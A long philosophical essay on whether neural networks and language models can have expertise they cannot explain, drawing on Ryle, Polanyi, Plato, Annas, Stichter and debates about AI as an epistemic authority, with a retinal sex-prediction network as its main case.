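# Whether AI systems can hold non-propositional expertise that resists explanation

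## What it means for expertise to be non-propositional or to resist explanation

Non-propositional expertise is skill in judging or acting that does not consist in knowing that certain statements are true. A doctor who recognises an illness at a glance may have it, as may a cyclist who stays upright. Philosophers since Plato have disagreed about whether people who judge well but cannot explain how they do it count as experts. The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence (AI), because engineers build systems that learn skills from examples rather than written instructions.

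Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, provide a clear example of skill without explanation. Eye doctors search them for signs of disease but are not trained to tell a man's retina from a woman's. Poplin and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained neural networks on data from 284,335 patients and found that the networks could tell the difference. They achieved an AUC of 0.97, which means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's chosen at random, the network ranks the pair correctly about 97% of the time. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, later gave the task to 26 ophthalmologists, who did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. The network gives no reason for its answer. Whether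 it is an expert depends partly on how expertise is defined. The ethicist Bruce Weinstein distinguishes expertise in performing well from expertise in justifying one's judgements, and the network has at most the former.

### How a network learns from examples

The reasons are missing because of how engineers make such a system. A neural network is a program that consists mostly of numbers, called weights. The photograph enters as numbers too, one or more for each dot of the picture. Each unit in the network multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function:

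output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, the w's are the weights and b is another adjustable number. The output feeds the next layer of units, and so on up to the last layer, which here has two units, one for each sex. Image networks of this kind have tens of millions of weights.

Training sets the weights. The computer runs a labelled photograph through the network and measures how far the output lies from the correct label. This distance is the loss, L. For each weight it then calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would have made the loss smaller, and moves the weight a small step η in that direction:

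w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Then it does the same with further photographs, many thousands of times. *Learning from small data* (2023), another study of sex and the retina, defines training this way, as approximately minimising the misfit between predictions and labels. Delavari and colleagues started with a network already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs. They gave it a new last layer with random weights and trained it on about 70% of their 4,746 retinal images, going through them about a hundred times. They held back the rest to choose settings and to test the network on images that had not been used to adjust its weights.

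Programmers entered rules directly into older symbolic systems. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) gives the example of Cyc, whose written rules could be read by a person with access and enough background. A neural network has no such store of rules, and nobody enters a rule such as "men's eyes have more branching vessels" into it. Its weights determine what happens to an input, and a single weight does not generally correspond to a single rule.

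A trained network can still contain something like a rule. Budding describes a vision network that labelled pictures of horses correctly. When Lapuschkin and colleagues examined it in 2019, they found that it relied on a watermark that happened to be on all the horse pictures in the training set. Training had produced the rule "watermark means horse", which nobody had written into the program.

A language model is a neural network that learns from text in the same way. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the weights so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. Current models use a design called the transformer, in which the weights also determine how much each earlier token affects the processing of the current one. A chatbot such as ChatGPT produces an essay by repeating this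 prediction, usually after its developers have trained it further on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers. The retina network can output only its two numbers, whereas a language model will output a paragraph of reasons for almost anything on request. This difference matters for the question of explanation because the stated reasons may or may not report what actually produced the answer.

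### Knowing how, and knowing more than one can tell

The vocabulary for non-propositional expertise comes from work on human skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* surveys a debate that goes back to the British philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Ryle distinguished knowing that something is the case, such as that Turin is in Italy, from knowing how to do something, such as play the piano. He denied that knowing how is a kind of knowing that, chiefly because he thought the opposite view led to an infinite regress. He also pointed to a difference in how people learn: "Truths can be imparted, procedures can only be inculcated." His opponents, the intellectualists, reply that knowing how to do something is knowing a fact, that a certain way is a way to do it.

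Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in the essay *Tacit Knowing* (1962) that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can keep his balance with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how he does it. Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A batsman attends to the ball and merely relies on his awareness of the bat; if he looks at the bat, he misses the stroke. People know tacitly what they rely on in this way while attending to something else, and they can usually describe it only badly or not at all. Polanyi extended the point from bodily skills to judgement, as when a doctor examines a patient, a taxonomist classifies a new insect, or anyone recognises a face.

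He also cited experiments. Lazarus and McCleary flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. Their subjects soon anticipated the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but named the wrong syllables when asked which ones preceded a shock.

"Tacit knowledge" has since acquired other senses. The philosopher Martin Davies, whose definition Budding applies to language models, uses it to mean a rule that nobody has written into a system but that corresponds to a real cause of its behaviour. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) discusses the work of Collins and Thorne, who use it to mean a community's shared sense, formed in talk among small groups of specialists, of which papers to take seriously. They argue that language models cannot currently acquire this sense. A system could have tacit knowledge as Davies defines it but not as Collins and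 Thorne do.

### Four separate claims

Someone who calls a skill tacit, or says that it resists explanation, may be making any of four claims:

- The content of the skill is not propositional.
- Its holder cannot state it.
- It is opaque, meaning that observers cannot at present describe how it works in terms they understand.
- It is indescribable in principle, meaning that no description exists above the level of individual neurons or weights, whatever tools observers have.

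Swimming illustrates non-propositional content. Suppose an instructor points at a swimmer and tells a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes this, and it is true, but the beginner may still drown if thrown into the pool. Anti-intellectualists conclude that knowing how to swim is not a matter of knowing such truths. If they are right, their conclusion is about what the swimmer has and does not limit what an observer can say about it. A physiologist can describe a heartbeat in great detail although no heart holds a proposition. Cognitive psychologists already describe the motor representations behind skilled movement, which several philosophers in this debate regard as non-conceptual. Such a description can be accurate even though reading it would not teach anyone to swim.

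Catching a fly ball is a good example of a skill that people can have without being able to state it. Gigerenzer (2021), in *Embodied Heuristics*, reports that most baseball outfielders cannot explain how they catch a ball. Researchers can explain it with a simple rule. Once the ball is high in the air, the player keeps his eyes on it and adjusts his running speed so that the angle of his gaze stays constant. Experiments suggest that players actually use this rule. A player who unconsciously calculated the landing point would run straight there and wait, but players in experiments catch the ball on the run, sometimes follow a slight arc, and are poor at judging where it will land, as the gaze rule predicts.

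People can also use the rule knowingly. After geese disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 in 2009, the pilots judged whether they could glide to an airport by watching its position in the windshield. If it rose, they would fall short. They landed in the Hudson River instead. On Gigerenzer's account, the process is the same whether or not the person can state it, so being unable to state it is evidence about the person's access to the skill and only weak evidence about the skill itself. The observer who describes a skill need not be human. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents language models as a way to extract decision steps from experts' behaviour and put them into words for novices.

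Malik (2021), in *Tacit Knowing*, follows the educational researcher Georg Hans Neuweg in distinguishing a weak concept of tacit knowing from a strong one. On the weak concept, the cyclist cannot put the skill into words but a physicist can. On the strong concept, nobody can under any circumstances. Malik places Polanyi on the strong side, but Polanyi's own essay grants that it "may be possible to find out how we keep our balance on a bicycle". Polanyi gives two reasons for saying that something always remains untold. The first is that a learner who has mastered the separate movements must still discover how to combine them, which is true but is a point about teaching. The second is that every explanation uses words whose meaning the listener must grasp without further explanation, or the explaining would never end. This applies equally to a sentence about the chemistry of water, so it gives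 no reason to think expert skill is harder to describe than anything else.

The retina network was opaque in 2017, and later work shows how opacity can shrink. Poplin and colleagues mapped the image areas that counted most in the network's decisions. For sex, the maps highlighted the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye) in 78% of samples and the blood vessels in 71%. Such a map shows where the network gets its information, but not what matters about those places. Delavari and colleagues used similar pictures from their own network only as a source of guesses. They listed 14 possible differences between men's and women's retinas, tested them on 100 new photographs, and tested the nine that held up on 400 more. Five held up again: in men, the vessels are longer in total, have more branches, have more branching points, and cover more of one quadrant of the retina, and the area around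 the optic disc is darker. The differences are slight, which may be why nobody had noticed them. In an earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), they ranged from about 0.19 to 0.30 standard deviations. After a short training session on the five features, the ophthalmologists improved greatly.

So after six years, part of an unexplained skill had become teachable. Another group, Yamashita and colleagues, combined the differences they had measured and reached 77.9% accuracy, which Delavari and colleagues judge to be far below the best networks. A feature may also differ between the sexes without the network using it. The case shows that people may later be able to describe a skill that nobody can describe now, but it leaves open whether a complete description exists.

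Budding makes the same distinction within tacit knowledge. Suppose a network has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, and researchers need special tools to find where it implements the rule. The knowledge is tacit only in an epistemic sense, because finding it takes work. It would be tacit in a metaphysical sense if the structures that steer the output had no meaningful description even in principle. However, Budding adds that what counts as describable depends on the observer's concepts, and a structure that everyday language cannot capture may be describable in a technical vocabulary that scientists develop later.

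There is no undisputed example of a skill that is indescribable in principle. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, argues that language models have such skills. If a complete set of human-readable rules described everything a model does, Cheng reasons, those rules would amount to an expert system, a program of if-then rules of the kind engineers wrote in the 1980s after interviewing specialists. Cheng concludes that no such set of rules can exist, because expert systems are weaker than language models. But the proof requires every possible expert system to be weaker, and history shows this only for the ones people actually built. An expert system derived from a finished model would, by assumption, match it. Cheng also requires an explanation to consist of rules that cover all inputs, a standard that few explanations of anything would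 meet.

Cheng also argues that words and rules cannot capture the skill of Cook Ding, the butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi*, because they are discrete and the variables in his skill continuously depend on one another. The right angle of his wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force he used a moment before. But the outfielder's speed and angle of gaze also continuously depend on one another, and a single sentence is enough to describe how. That sentence leaves out the muscles, but it is still a description well above the level of neurons. Cheng's argument does not show that Cook Ding's skill lacks a similar description.

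The claims also require different kinds of evidence. Whether know-how is propositional is largely a philosophical question, though the psychology of movement offers some help. Experiments can test whether a person or language model can state a skill it holds. The experimenter changes something that ought not to matter, sees whether the judgement changes, and checks whether the person or model mentions the change. Opacity is studied through interpretability research, which examines the internal states of trained networks, and through work like that on the retina. If such research fails to explain a skill, this shows only that the skill is opaque for now. Even a long series of failures, such as programmers' attempts to write down by hand what specialists know, does not prove that a skill is indescribable. Proving that would take an argument covering descriptions nobody has yet tried, and one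 good description of the skill would refute it.

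## Whether an expert must be able to give an account

One reason to deny that the retina network is an expert is that it cannot justify its answers. This assumes the articulacy requirement, the claim that an expert must be able to state the principles behind their skilled judgements. Greek writers were already arguing about this claim in the fourth century BC, using doctors, cooks and public speakers as examples.

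### Craft and knack

Plato's *Gorgias*, a dialogue of about 380 BC, distinguishes a craft (*technē* in Greek), which rests on an understanding of its subject, from a knack, which people pick up by practice. Socrates, the main speaker, classes cookery as a knack. In W.R.M. Lamb's 1925 translation, he says it "has no account to give" of the real nature of its ingredients and methods, so cooks cannot explain why they work. He later says that medicine is a craft because doctors have investigated the nature of the patient and the causes of what they do, and can give an account of both. Cooks, he says, aim to please people without having studied what pleasure is or what produces it.

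Socrates also complains that cookery aims at the pleasant and ignores what is best. He imagines a cook and a doctor competing before an audience of children to show which of them understands healthy food, and says the doctor would starve to death. But the cook in this story is wrong about food as well as unable to explain it, so the story does not test whether an expert must be able to explain their skill. A proper test needs a cook who reliably picks the healthy dish but cannot say why. Socrates would presumably still refuse to call this a craft, since he will not call anything irrational a craft, but the contest does not support that refusal.

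### The ancient case for experience

Polus, a follower of the rhetoric teacher Gorgias, holds the rival view. Near the start of the dialogue, Plato has him say that people discovered the crafts through experience, and that experience makes life proceed by craft and inexperience by chance. Isocrates, Plato's competitor as a teacher in Athens, held that practical skill comes from natural talent, practice and instruction. Stichter (2007), in *Ethical Expertise*, follows the scholar D.S. Hutchinson in treating practice as the main point of disagreement. The Socratic side dismissed what Isocrates taught as rules of thumb.

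*On Ancient Medicine*, a treatise attributed to Hippocrates, challenges Plato on medicine, his own best example. It attacks doctors who begin from a hypothesis, such as that heat, cold, moisture or dryness causes all disease. It argues that medicine does not need one because it grew out of trial and error. The sick did badly on the food of the healthy, so people looked for food that suited them. The treatise's evidence that this produced a real craft, in the translation that the James Lind Library quotes, is that some practitioners are bad and others much better. If there were no craft, results would depend on chance and all doctors would do equally well.

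The same author insists that a doctor who cannot make ordinary people understand him has missed the mark. The author thought medical skill came from experience, but still expected doctors to explain themselves in terms the patient could recognise, rather than in terms of the ultimate nature of the body.

Stichter places Aristotle on the side of experience as well. Aristotle says that people become builders by building, and he denies that statements about action can be precise. He also counts as skill a doctor's knowledge that a certain cure has helped feverish patients of a certain constitution, which requires no theory of the whole body. But a few lines after that example in the *Metaphysics*, he adds that people with a craft know the cause, while people with mere experience know only that something is so, and that being able to teach is a sign of knowledge. He also grants there that experienced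 people often succeed better than those who have only the theory. Aristotle therefore agrees with Polus about what produces success and with Plato about what deserves to be called knowledge.

### Annas's three conditions

The philosopher Julia Annas revived Plato's position in the 1990s as part of an argument that moral virtue is a kind of skill, or is built like one. As Stichter sets out her view, a genuine skill meets three conditions:

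- It can be taught. The expert has learned something, including the theory behind the skill, and can pass it on.
- The expert has a unified grasp of the field, meaning the principles that apply across all of it. A mechanic who can fix only Toyotas does not have the skill of fixing cars.
- The expert can give an account. She can explain and justify her particular decisions, and do so from her grasp of those principles.

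Annas requires the expert herself, not just somebody else, to be able to state the principles. Her reason comes from ethics. She wants virtue to involve reflection, so that a good person works out the general principles behind her own decisions. She opposes philosophers who regard virtue as a sensitivity to particular situations that no principle captures, and Stichter suggests that John McDowell is one of them. McDowell holds that a kind person need only see an act as "the thing to do" and can leave it to a more articulate observer to classify it as kind. If virtue is a skill, and a genuine skill requires being able to state its principles, then McDowell's kind person falls short of virtue.

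Annas grants that gardeners can have expertise without being able to state the principles it rests on, and she anticipates the reader who learned plumbing "just by watching old Joe over there". She replies that Socrates was interested in the structure that some skills have, because virtue has it too. In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011) she adds that many of the inarticulate cases depend on technical mastery or natural talent. This is a large concession for anyone asking about diagnosis or chess rather than virtue. Her claim is now that some skills are articulate and that virtue resembles those, which is compatible with many experts being unable to explain themselves.

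### Stichter's objections

Stichter first objects that Annas assumes there are skills of the kind she describes. Her only example is medicine, and she supports it by quoting Socrates, although the Greeks disputed the nature of medical skill. According to Hutchinson, Plato himself later came to regard medicine as an imprecise skill derived from experience. Stichter's later chapter, *Philosophical and Psychological Accounts of Expertise and Experts*, adds modern evidence about doctors. The same physician can be strong on some types of case and weak on others, depending on which ones they have seen, so examiners need about 14 to 18 cases to measure clinical skill reliably. If doctors worked mainly from principles that covered the whole field, we would expect their performance to be more even. Annas could answer that doctors share the principles but differ in their practice at applying them,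 though practice would then account for much of their skill.

The second objection is that inarticulate experts exist. Stichter's main example is a psychiatric nurse whom Patricia Benner quotes in a study of nursing. The nurse says that when she tells a doctor a patient is psychotic, she does not always know how to justify the claim, but she adds, "I am never wrong." She has more than 15 years of experience, and nurses and physicians respect her judgement. Studies in other fields also find that experts often misdescribe how they reach their decisions.

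The nurse is a weaker example than Stichter's chess master. She claims that she is never wrong, which Stichter softens to "reliably (though probably not always) correct" without giving an error rate. The main evidence for her reliability is what colleagues think of her, and colleagues can share a mistake. She also says she is looking for words within the jargon of her profession, so part of her trouble explaining herself may be vocabulary. If the chess master can say only "I saw that it was the right move to make", this does not count against him as long as he keeps winning, because anyone can check who won.

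A defender of Plato could still reply that the chess master has a superb knack rather than a skill. Examples cannot refute this reply, because it rules out in advance any skill that its holder cannot explain. Stichter objects that dismissing counterexamples by definition makes the account of skill uninformative. The comparison with skill was supposed to explain virtue through something familiar, and it cannot do so if most familiar skills do not count as skills.

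### Whether explaining makes a performer better

The philosopher Tsai tries to break this deadlock from a premise both sides accept, that experts succeed at what they do. Tsai thinks that Annas does have an argument for the articulacy requirement and can answer the counterexamples, but finds neither the argument nor the answer convincing. The replacement is an argument from success:

1. A practical skill alone lets its holder succeed in a limited variety of situations.
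2. The ability to explain the skill includes the ability to say why a certain way of doing things would fail, and so to assess risks.
3. Someone who has both can therefore succeed in a greater variety of situations.
4. So articulacy belongs to expertise itself and is not just a useful extra for teachers.

Suppose two bakers move to a town high in the mountains, where dough rises faster. One can explain how gas makes dough rise, and she shortens the rising time before baking her first loaf. The other bakes by feel and spoils several loaves before she adjusts. The first baker's understanding has made her more successful, as we would expect from Tsai's argument.

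The difficulty is in the last step. Stamina also lets a surgeon succeed in more operations, but we don't conclude that stamina is part of what surgical expertise means. To show that articulacy is required, Tsai needs to identify a range of situations that every expert must be able to handle and that only articulate people can handle. That range will differ between fields, because a doctor may face a new disease while a chess player always plays on a board of the same size.

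A baker might understand dough well enough to adjust at once and still be unable to put her understanding into words. If so, her quick adjustment depends on grasping how dough behaves and not on being able to state it. Stichter's later chapter describes something similar in research on fire crew commanders. In an unusual fire, an experienced commander imagines how a plan would unfold and drops it if it seems likely to go wrong. This takes conscious thought, but the commander does not consult rules and may be unable to say why that plan came to mind.

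Stichter has the stronger case about skill in general. Annas hardly contests the point, and Tsai's argument gives experts a good reason to become articulate but doesn't show that they must already be so. The articulacy requirement is more plausible in ethics, and Stichter's explanation for this is useful well beyond ethics. He says that people demand more of an account in moral matters because the stakes are high, because there is no simple measure of success, and because they disagree about who the experts are. Moral decisions are not won or lost as chess games are. Outsiders can recognise an expert who never explains anything if they can check the results. Otherwise, the account may be most of their evidence that someone is an expert, whether or not being able to give one is part of expertise.

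*Knowing more than we can tell* (2017), an article on virtue and practical skill, takes a position between these two. It criticises both Annas and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thinks that experts normally act without reasons or rules and reads Plato's *Euthyphro* as a case of an expert failing to supply them. The article proposes that skilled people perceive situations through concepts, so their understanding is not blind, even though they cannot put all of it into statements. On this view, experts should be able to give some account of what they know, but not a complete one.

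### Two kinds of expertise

Weinstein (1993), in *What is an expert?*, distinguishes two kinds of expertise, only one of which requires the ability to give an account. Epistemic, or account-giving, expertise is the ability to give strong justifications for many claims in a field. Performative, or skill-based, expertise is the ability to exercise a skill well by the standards of a practice. Weinstein calls the two conceptually and logically distinct, which means that having one does not entail having the other. A historian of the violin may be able to defend hundreds of claims about bowing and still play badly, while a fine violinist may have nothing to say about bowing at all.

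Grundmann, in *Experts*, separates performative experts, such as carpenters and chess players, from cognitive experts, who competently produce judgements. The division is easy to apply to violinists but harder to apply to people whose skill is judging. A doctor's diagnosis, for example, is both something the doctor does and a claim that may be true or false. Grundmann leaves open whether judging is also a kind of doing. If it is, a doctor who diagnoses well but cannot explain the diagnoses is a performative expert.

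The philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard for expertise in knowing does not mention justification. As Watson summarises it in *Expertise and Cognition*, an expert has at least a minimum number of true beliefs in a domain, and has more true beliefs and fewer false ones than most people. Benner's nurse could meet this standard while failing Weinstein's standard for epistemic expertise. So even philosophers explicitly discussing expertise in knowing disagree about whether it includes giving reasons.

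Watson doubts the split between performing and knowing for another reason. An expert in mathematics or art history not only recalls facts but sees how they are connected, uses the connections to solve problems, and adapts the solutions to new problems. Psychologists such as K. Anders Ericsson trace this ability to long, specialised practice, which is also how they explain athletic skill. This is a good objection to treating a knowledgeable expert as a store of true statements. It does not refute Weinstein's logical point, because two abilities can both come from practice and still be distinct. For example, people learn both to read and to write by practising, and many read much better than they write.

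Grundmann tests definitions of a cognitive expert against cases, two of which bear on AI. The first is Srinivasa Ramanujan, the Indian mathematician who found correct solutions to many complex problems without having proofs of them. Grundmann considers him an expert who lacked understanding, and concludes that expertise does not require it. But a person who repeatedly finds deep and correct formulas presumably understands something about numbers, even if he cannot prove the formulas. The case is therefore stronger evidence against requiring experts to give an account than against requiring them to understand. Some of Ramanujan's claims, including ones about the distribution of prime numbers, were false, and other mathematicians needed proofs to find out which of his results to believe.

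In the second case, a man named Max knows no advanced mathematics, but his close friend Andrew is a mathematician who immediately answers any question he asks. Max can therefore reliably give true answers to almost any mathematical question, but he is clearly not an expert, because he cannot do any of the mathematics himself. Reliability is not sufficient for expertise if it depends on someone else's competence in this way. Grundmann considers a definition that excludes Max. It requires an expert to have more evidence than most people, to reason from it better than they do, and to be competent because of these two advantages. It does not require the expert to be able to report the reasoning.

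### An AI system that judges well and explains badly

By the skill-based standard, the retina network does well at a very narrow task that ophthalmologists could not do without training. Unlike Max, it could not have acquired its skill from a specialist, because no specialist had it. The labels in its training data gave each patient's sex but no explanation of how to see it.

Weinstein's performative expert must perform well "according to the rules and virtues of a practice", so correct answers are not enough. The network that labelled horse pictures by their watermark answered correctly without being good at recognising horses, and testing it on similar pictures could not have revealed this. So even the skill-based standard, which does not require the system to explain anything, requires somebody to know that the system will still succeed when conditions change. They can learn this by testing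 it on different images or by examining how it works.

By the account-giving standard the retina network fails completely. The five differences that researchers later found are their account and not the network's.

Language models are harder to classify because they readily give reasons for their answers. They could meet Weinstein's standard, which requires strong justifications for propositions, without meeting Annas's, which requires experts to explain and justify their own decisions. Suppose a language model names the correct disease and then gives a sound textbook argument for the diagnosis, but the argument played no part in producing the diagnosis. A doctor can check the argument and find it convincing, so the model has met Weinstein's standard in this case. It has not met Annas's, because it has not given a faithful explanation, one that reports the factors that actually produced the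 judgement.

Whether a listener needs an argument for an expert's conclusion or an account of how the expert reached it depends on what the listener wants to use it for. A valid proof establishes its theorem however the author found it. But someone who wants to know whether a model will diagnose the next patient correctly needs to know how it reached this diagnosis, and they can't learn that from a convincing argument produced afterwards.

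It would also be inconsistent to disqualify a model for explaining itself badly while accepting human experts who do the same. Anyone who calls Benner's nurse an expert because of her results needs a reason other than poor explanation to deny that a machine with better results is an expert. Several philosophers think there is such a reason.

### Experts and authorities

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue in *Experts or Authorities?* that AI systems cannot have epistemic expertise, however accurate they are. They start from virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the knower's intellectual abilities and character. On this approach, an expert must stand in the right relation to understanding and exercise intellectual abilities, and they hold that AI systems do neither. According to a summary by the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine in Zurich, the conclusion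 covers large language models, and AI can have at most a weak kind of authority in some contexts. The three authors do allow that when a person successfully makes an AI system part of their own thinking, the two together can form a hybrid that is both an expert and an authority.

The argument assumes that understanding is necessary for expertise, which Grundmann denies. The hybrid is also puzzling when the AI is opaque. An ophthalmologist who used the retina network in 2017 could have learned a patient's sex from its output, but neither she nor the network could have given an account of what distinguished the photographs. If the network lacked understanding, it is not obvious how adding her supplied it. Without understanding, she seems rather like Max relying on a very capable friend. Her position changed after the later study, when she could learn the five features and look for them herself.

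Other philosophers ask about authority instead. An epistemic authority is, roughly, a source that a person is right to rely on because it is in a much better position to know. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) points out that authority is relative to the person who relies on it, whereas an expert must be better than most of the community. A first-year medical student can be an authority on the heart for her younger brother without being an expert. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* also argues that the two concepts do not cover the same cases. *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority* (Majszak and Sartori, 2026) says that comparisons between AI and human experts were meant only to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust. It adds that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

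The usual argument against AI authorities is that an authority knows or understands more than a novice, that knowing requires beliefs, and that language models have none. Rico Hauswald (2025) considers three responses, which Mizrahi (2025) lists in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*: deny that the models are authorities, grant that they have beliefs, or change the definition of an authority. Hauswald changes the definition. On his account, deferring to a model means treating its outputs as indicators of truth strong enough to justify adopting the view they suggest. The outputs must be reliably related to what is true, but the model doesn't need to have beliefs.

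Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects that Hauswald's definition of an authority is too broad. The rings of a tree reliably indicate its age, so they would count as an authority on it. The objection shows that reliability alone does not capture what people mean by an authority, but it does not show that an authority must have beliefs. Unlike tree rings, which give the age of one tree, a medical system that answers many different questions about new cases is much more like a doctor, whether or not it believes anything.

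Mizrahi offers two reasons for refusing to call language models experts. The first is that they may be "bullshit machines", in the philosophers' sense of producing speech without regard for whether it is true. This is a good reason not to assume that a model is reliable, but a weaker reason to ignore one whose answers testers have found accurate, since a thermometer can be accurate without any regard for truth. The second is that a model cannot take responsibility for its outputs or be held accountable for them. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) raises a related problem. Scientists have to trust colleagues whose work they cannot check, and on the standard view such trust is possible only between agents who can be held accountable. Essentially opaque AI does not fit this view. Neither of these arguments about accountability is about skill, since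 a surgeon who leaves the country after an operation may escape accountability without becoming any less skilled.

Lange finds it intuitively compelling that AI systems already serve as authorities, and he takes this as a reason to reject any definition of authority that requires beliefs. His disagreement with those who accept such a definition depends on whether a person is more confident in the definition or in the example, so neither side can refute the other by repeating its own starting point.

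In *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, Kerasidou and Kerasidou ask what medical AI can claim to know, leaving aside the question of belief. They argue that medicine looks for causes as well as accurate correlations, so doctors should treat AI as a useful tool and not as an authority as long as it supplies only correlations. This is close to Socrates's complaint that the cook cannot tell the cause of anything. *On Ancient Medicine* suggests the reply that doctors were curing people long before anyone knew the causes.

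Lange is mainly concerned with how much weight a user should give an AI's output. He proposes that she treat it as one strong reason among others. He rejects the view that the output of a more reliable system should replace her own reasons entirely, which rests on the claim that mixing in her own judgement will on average make the result worse. He objects partly because, when the system gives no reasons, the user abandons her grounds for a belief and gets no others in exchange. On his account, she should hold back from deferring if the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable source disagrees, or if the system plausibly did not consider some of her evidence.

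A user can apply the last of these conditions to some opaque systems without any account from them. A doctor knows that a network which receives only a photograph has not used the patient's family history. The condition is harder to apply to a language model that was given the whole medical record. The doctor cannot tell from the answer alone whether the model gave any weight to a note on page 40, and the model's explanation helps only if it is faithful.

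### What conceptual argument can settle

Bell suggests that there may be no fact of the matter about what an epistemic authority is, because philosophers made up the category for their own purposes. "Expert" is an ordinary word, so a definition of it can be wrong. It would be wrong if it made Max an expert, or if it excluded a chess master for being unable to explain winning moves. But people use the word in both the skill-based and the account-giving sense, so ordinary use doesn't show which is correct. A hospital choosing a system to sort scans and a court asking a witness to defend an opinion have good reasons to apply different standards.

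Several of the arguments also rest on empirical premises. Tsai assumes that being able to explain a skill helps its holder succeed in more situations, which researchers could test in people and in models. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine's conclusion depends partly on what goes on inside AI systems. Experiments can measure how well a system understands a subject if understanding means being able to answer new questions about what would happen if things were different, but those experiments will not settle the matter if understanding requires conscious insight.

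Calling the retina network an expert does not change what a clinic needs to know about it, such as whether it works on photographs from a different camera.

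## Whether know-how is propositional and whether a network can have it

A chess master who can say only that she saw the right move seems to have know-how without knowing any truth about how to play. Intellectualists think she does know a fact about how to play but cannot put it into words. Neural networks raise a similar question, because training might leave a network with internal states that function as knowledge of a fact.

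### Ryle's regress

Ryle attacked the idea that acting intelligently means first consulting a truth and then acting on it. Hertzberg (2023), in *Acting Automatically*, points out that applying an instruction manual itself takes skill, since the reader has to know what a screwdriver is and how to use one. If every skilled performance followed a set of instructions, applying the manual would need a second set on how to apply the first, the second would need a third, and so on.

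The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out one version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever performs an action uses her knowledge of how to perform it.
2. Knowing how to perform it consists in knowing some proposition, p.
3. To use her knowledge of p, she has to contemplate p.
4. Contemplating p is also an action, so she has to use her knowledge of how to contemplate p.
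5. That knowledge consists in knowing another proposition, q, which she has to contemplate first.

The steps repeat without end, so she never acts. Since people do act, at least one of the first three claims must be false. Ryle rejected the second, which is the intellectualist's claim.

Ryle's opponents reject the first and third claims. A clown who tumbles on purpose uses knowledge of how to tumble, but a clumsy person who tumbles by accident does not. The first claim therefore holds only for intentional actions, and people often contemplate a proposition without intending to, as when a driver notices a red light and brakes. The philosopher Carl Ginet rejected the third claim. Someone who turns a doorknob and pushes to leave a room uses her knowledge that this opens the door, but she need not formulate any sentence about it. Jason Stanley, a leading intellectualist, adds that if using knowledge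 always required further know-how, then using know-how would too, and Ryle would face a regress of his own.

These replies defeat the argument as stated, but they have a drawback. A chess player may know hundreds of sound maxims, and much of her skill lies in having the right one guide her at the right moment. If this happens automatically, the intellectualist has stopped the regress by leaving an intelligent part of the performance outside the proposition. *Problems with Intellectualism* argues that the automatic mechanisms with which Stanley ends the regress cannot adequately account for skilful action.

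Philosophers also dispute what Ryle meant to refute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gilbert Ryle*, he denied that intelligence requires inner acts of apprehending truths, and critics who recast his target as inner states of grasping propositions beg the question against him. Either way, his regress argument works best against the view that a person consults a rule and then acts. It is much less effective against the view that a fact a person knows can guide her without her consulting it.

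### Knowing a fact in a practical way

Stanley and Timothy Williamson defended such a view in 2001, starting from grammar. If Mary knows where to find an Italian newspaper, she knows, of some place, that she can find one there. They analyse "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle" in the same way. *The Metaphysics of Malfunction* quotes the formula, on which the sentence is true if Hannah knows, of some relevant way w, that w is a way for her to ride a bicycle, and she "entertains this proposition under a practical mode of presentation". She need not know every way, just as someone who knows only one pasta recipe can still know how to make pasta.

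A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose a shopper sees on a security screen that a woman's bag is open, without realising that she is the woman. She knows something about her own bag, but she won't close it until she thinks of it as hers. Whether a fact leads her to act can therefore depend on how she thinks of it. Stanley and Williamson need this idea to explain how a beginner can watch a swimmer, learn that this is a way she could swim, and still be unable to swim. On their account, she knows the right fact but does not yet think of it in a practical way.

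Many philosophers find the practical mode obscure. John Koethe worries that it presupposes know-how, because it is hard to say what thinking practically about a way of swimming could be, other than knowing how to swim that way. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that the practical mode does not solve the beginner's problem. Stanley has also tried to distinguish the beginner from the swimmer without it. He says the beginner knows only how she could swim after training, whereas a swimmer knows how she can swim in her present physical state. But a skilled swimmer could forget how she swims and then watch a recording of herself from the day before. Since her body has not changed, she would learn a way she can swim in her present state, but she would still drown.

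Carlotta Pavese makes the practical mode much less obscure by comparing it to a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations the machine can already carry out. Similarly, a person represents swimming practically if she represents it through instructions whose every part she can execute. But this account also brings intellectualism closer to Ryle's view, since having the right kind of proposition in mind now requires having the ability.

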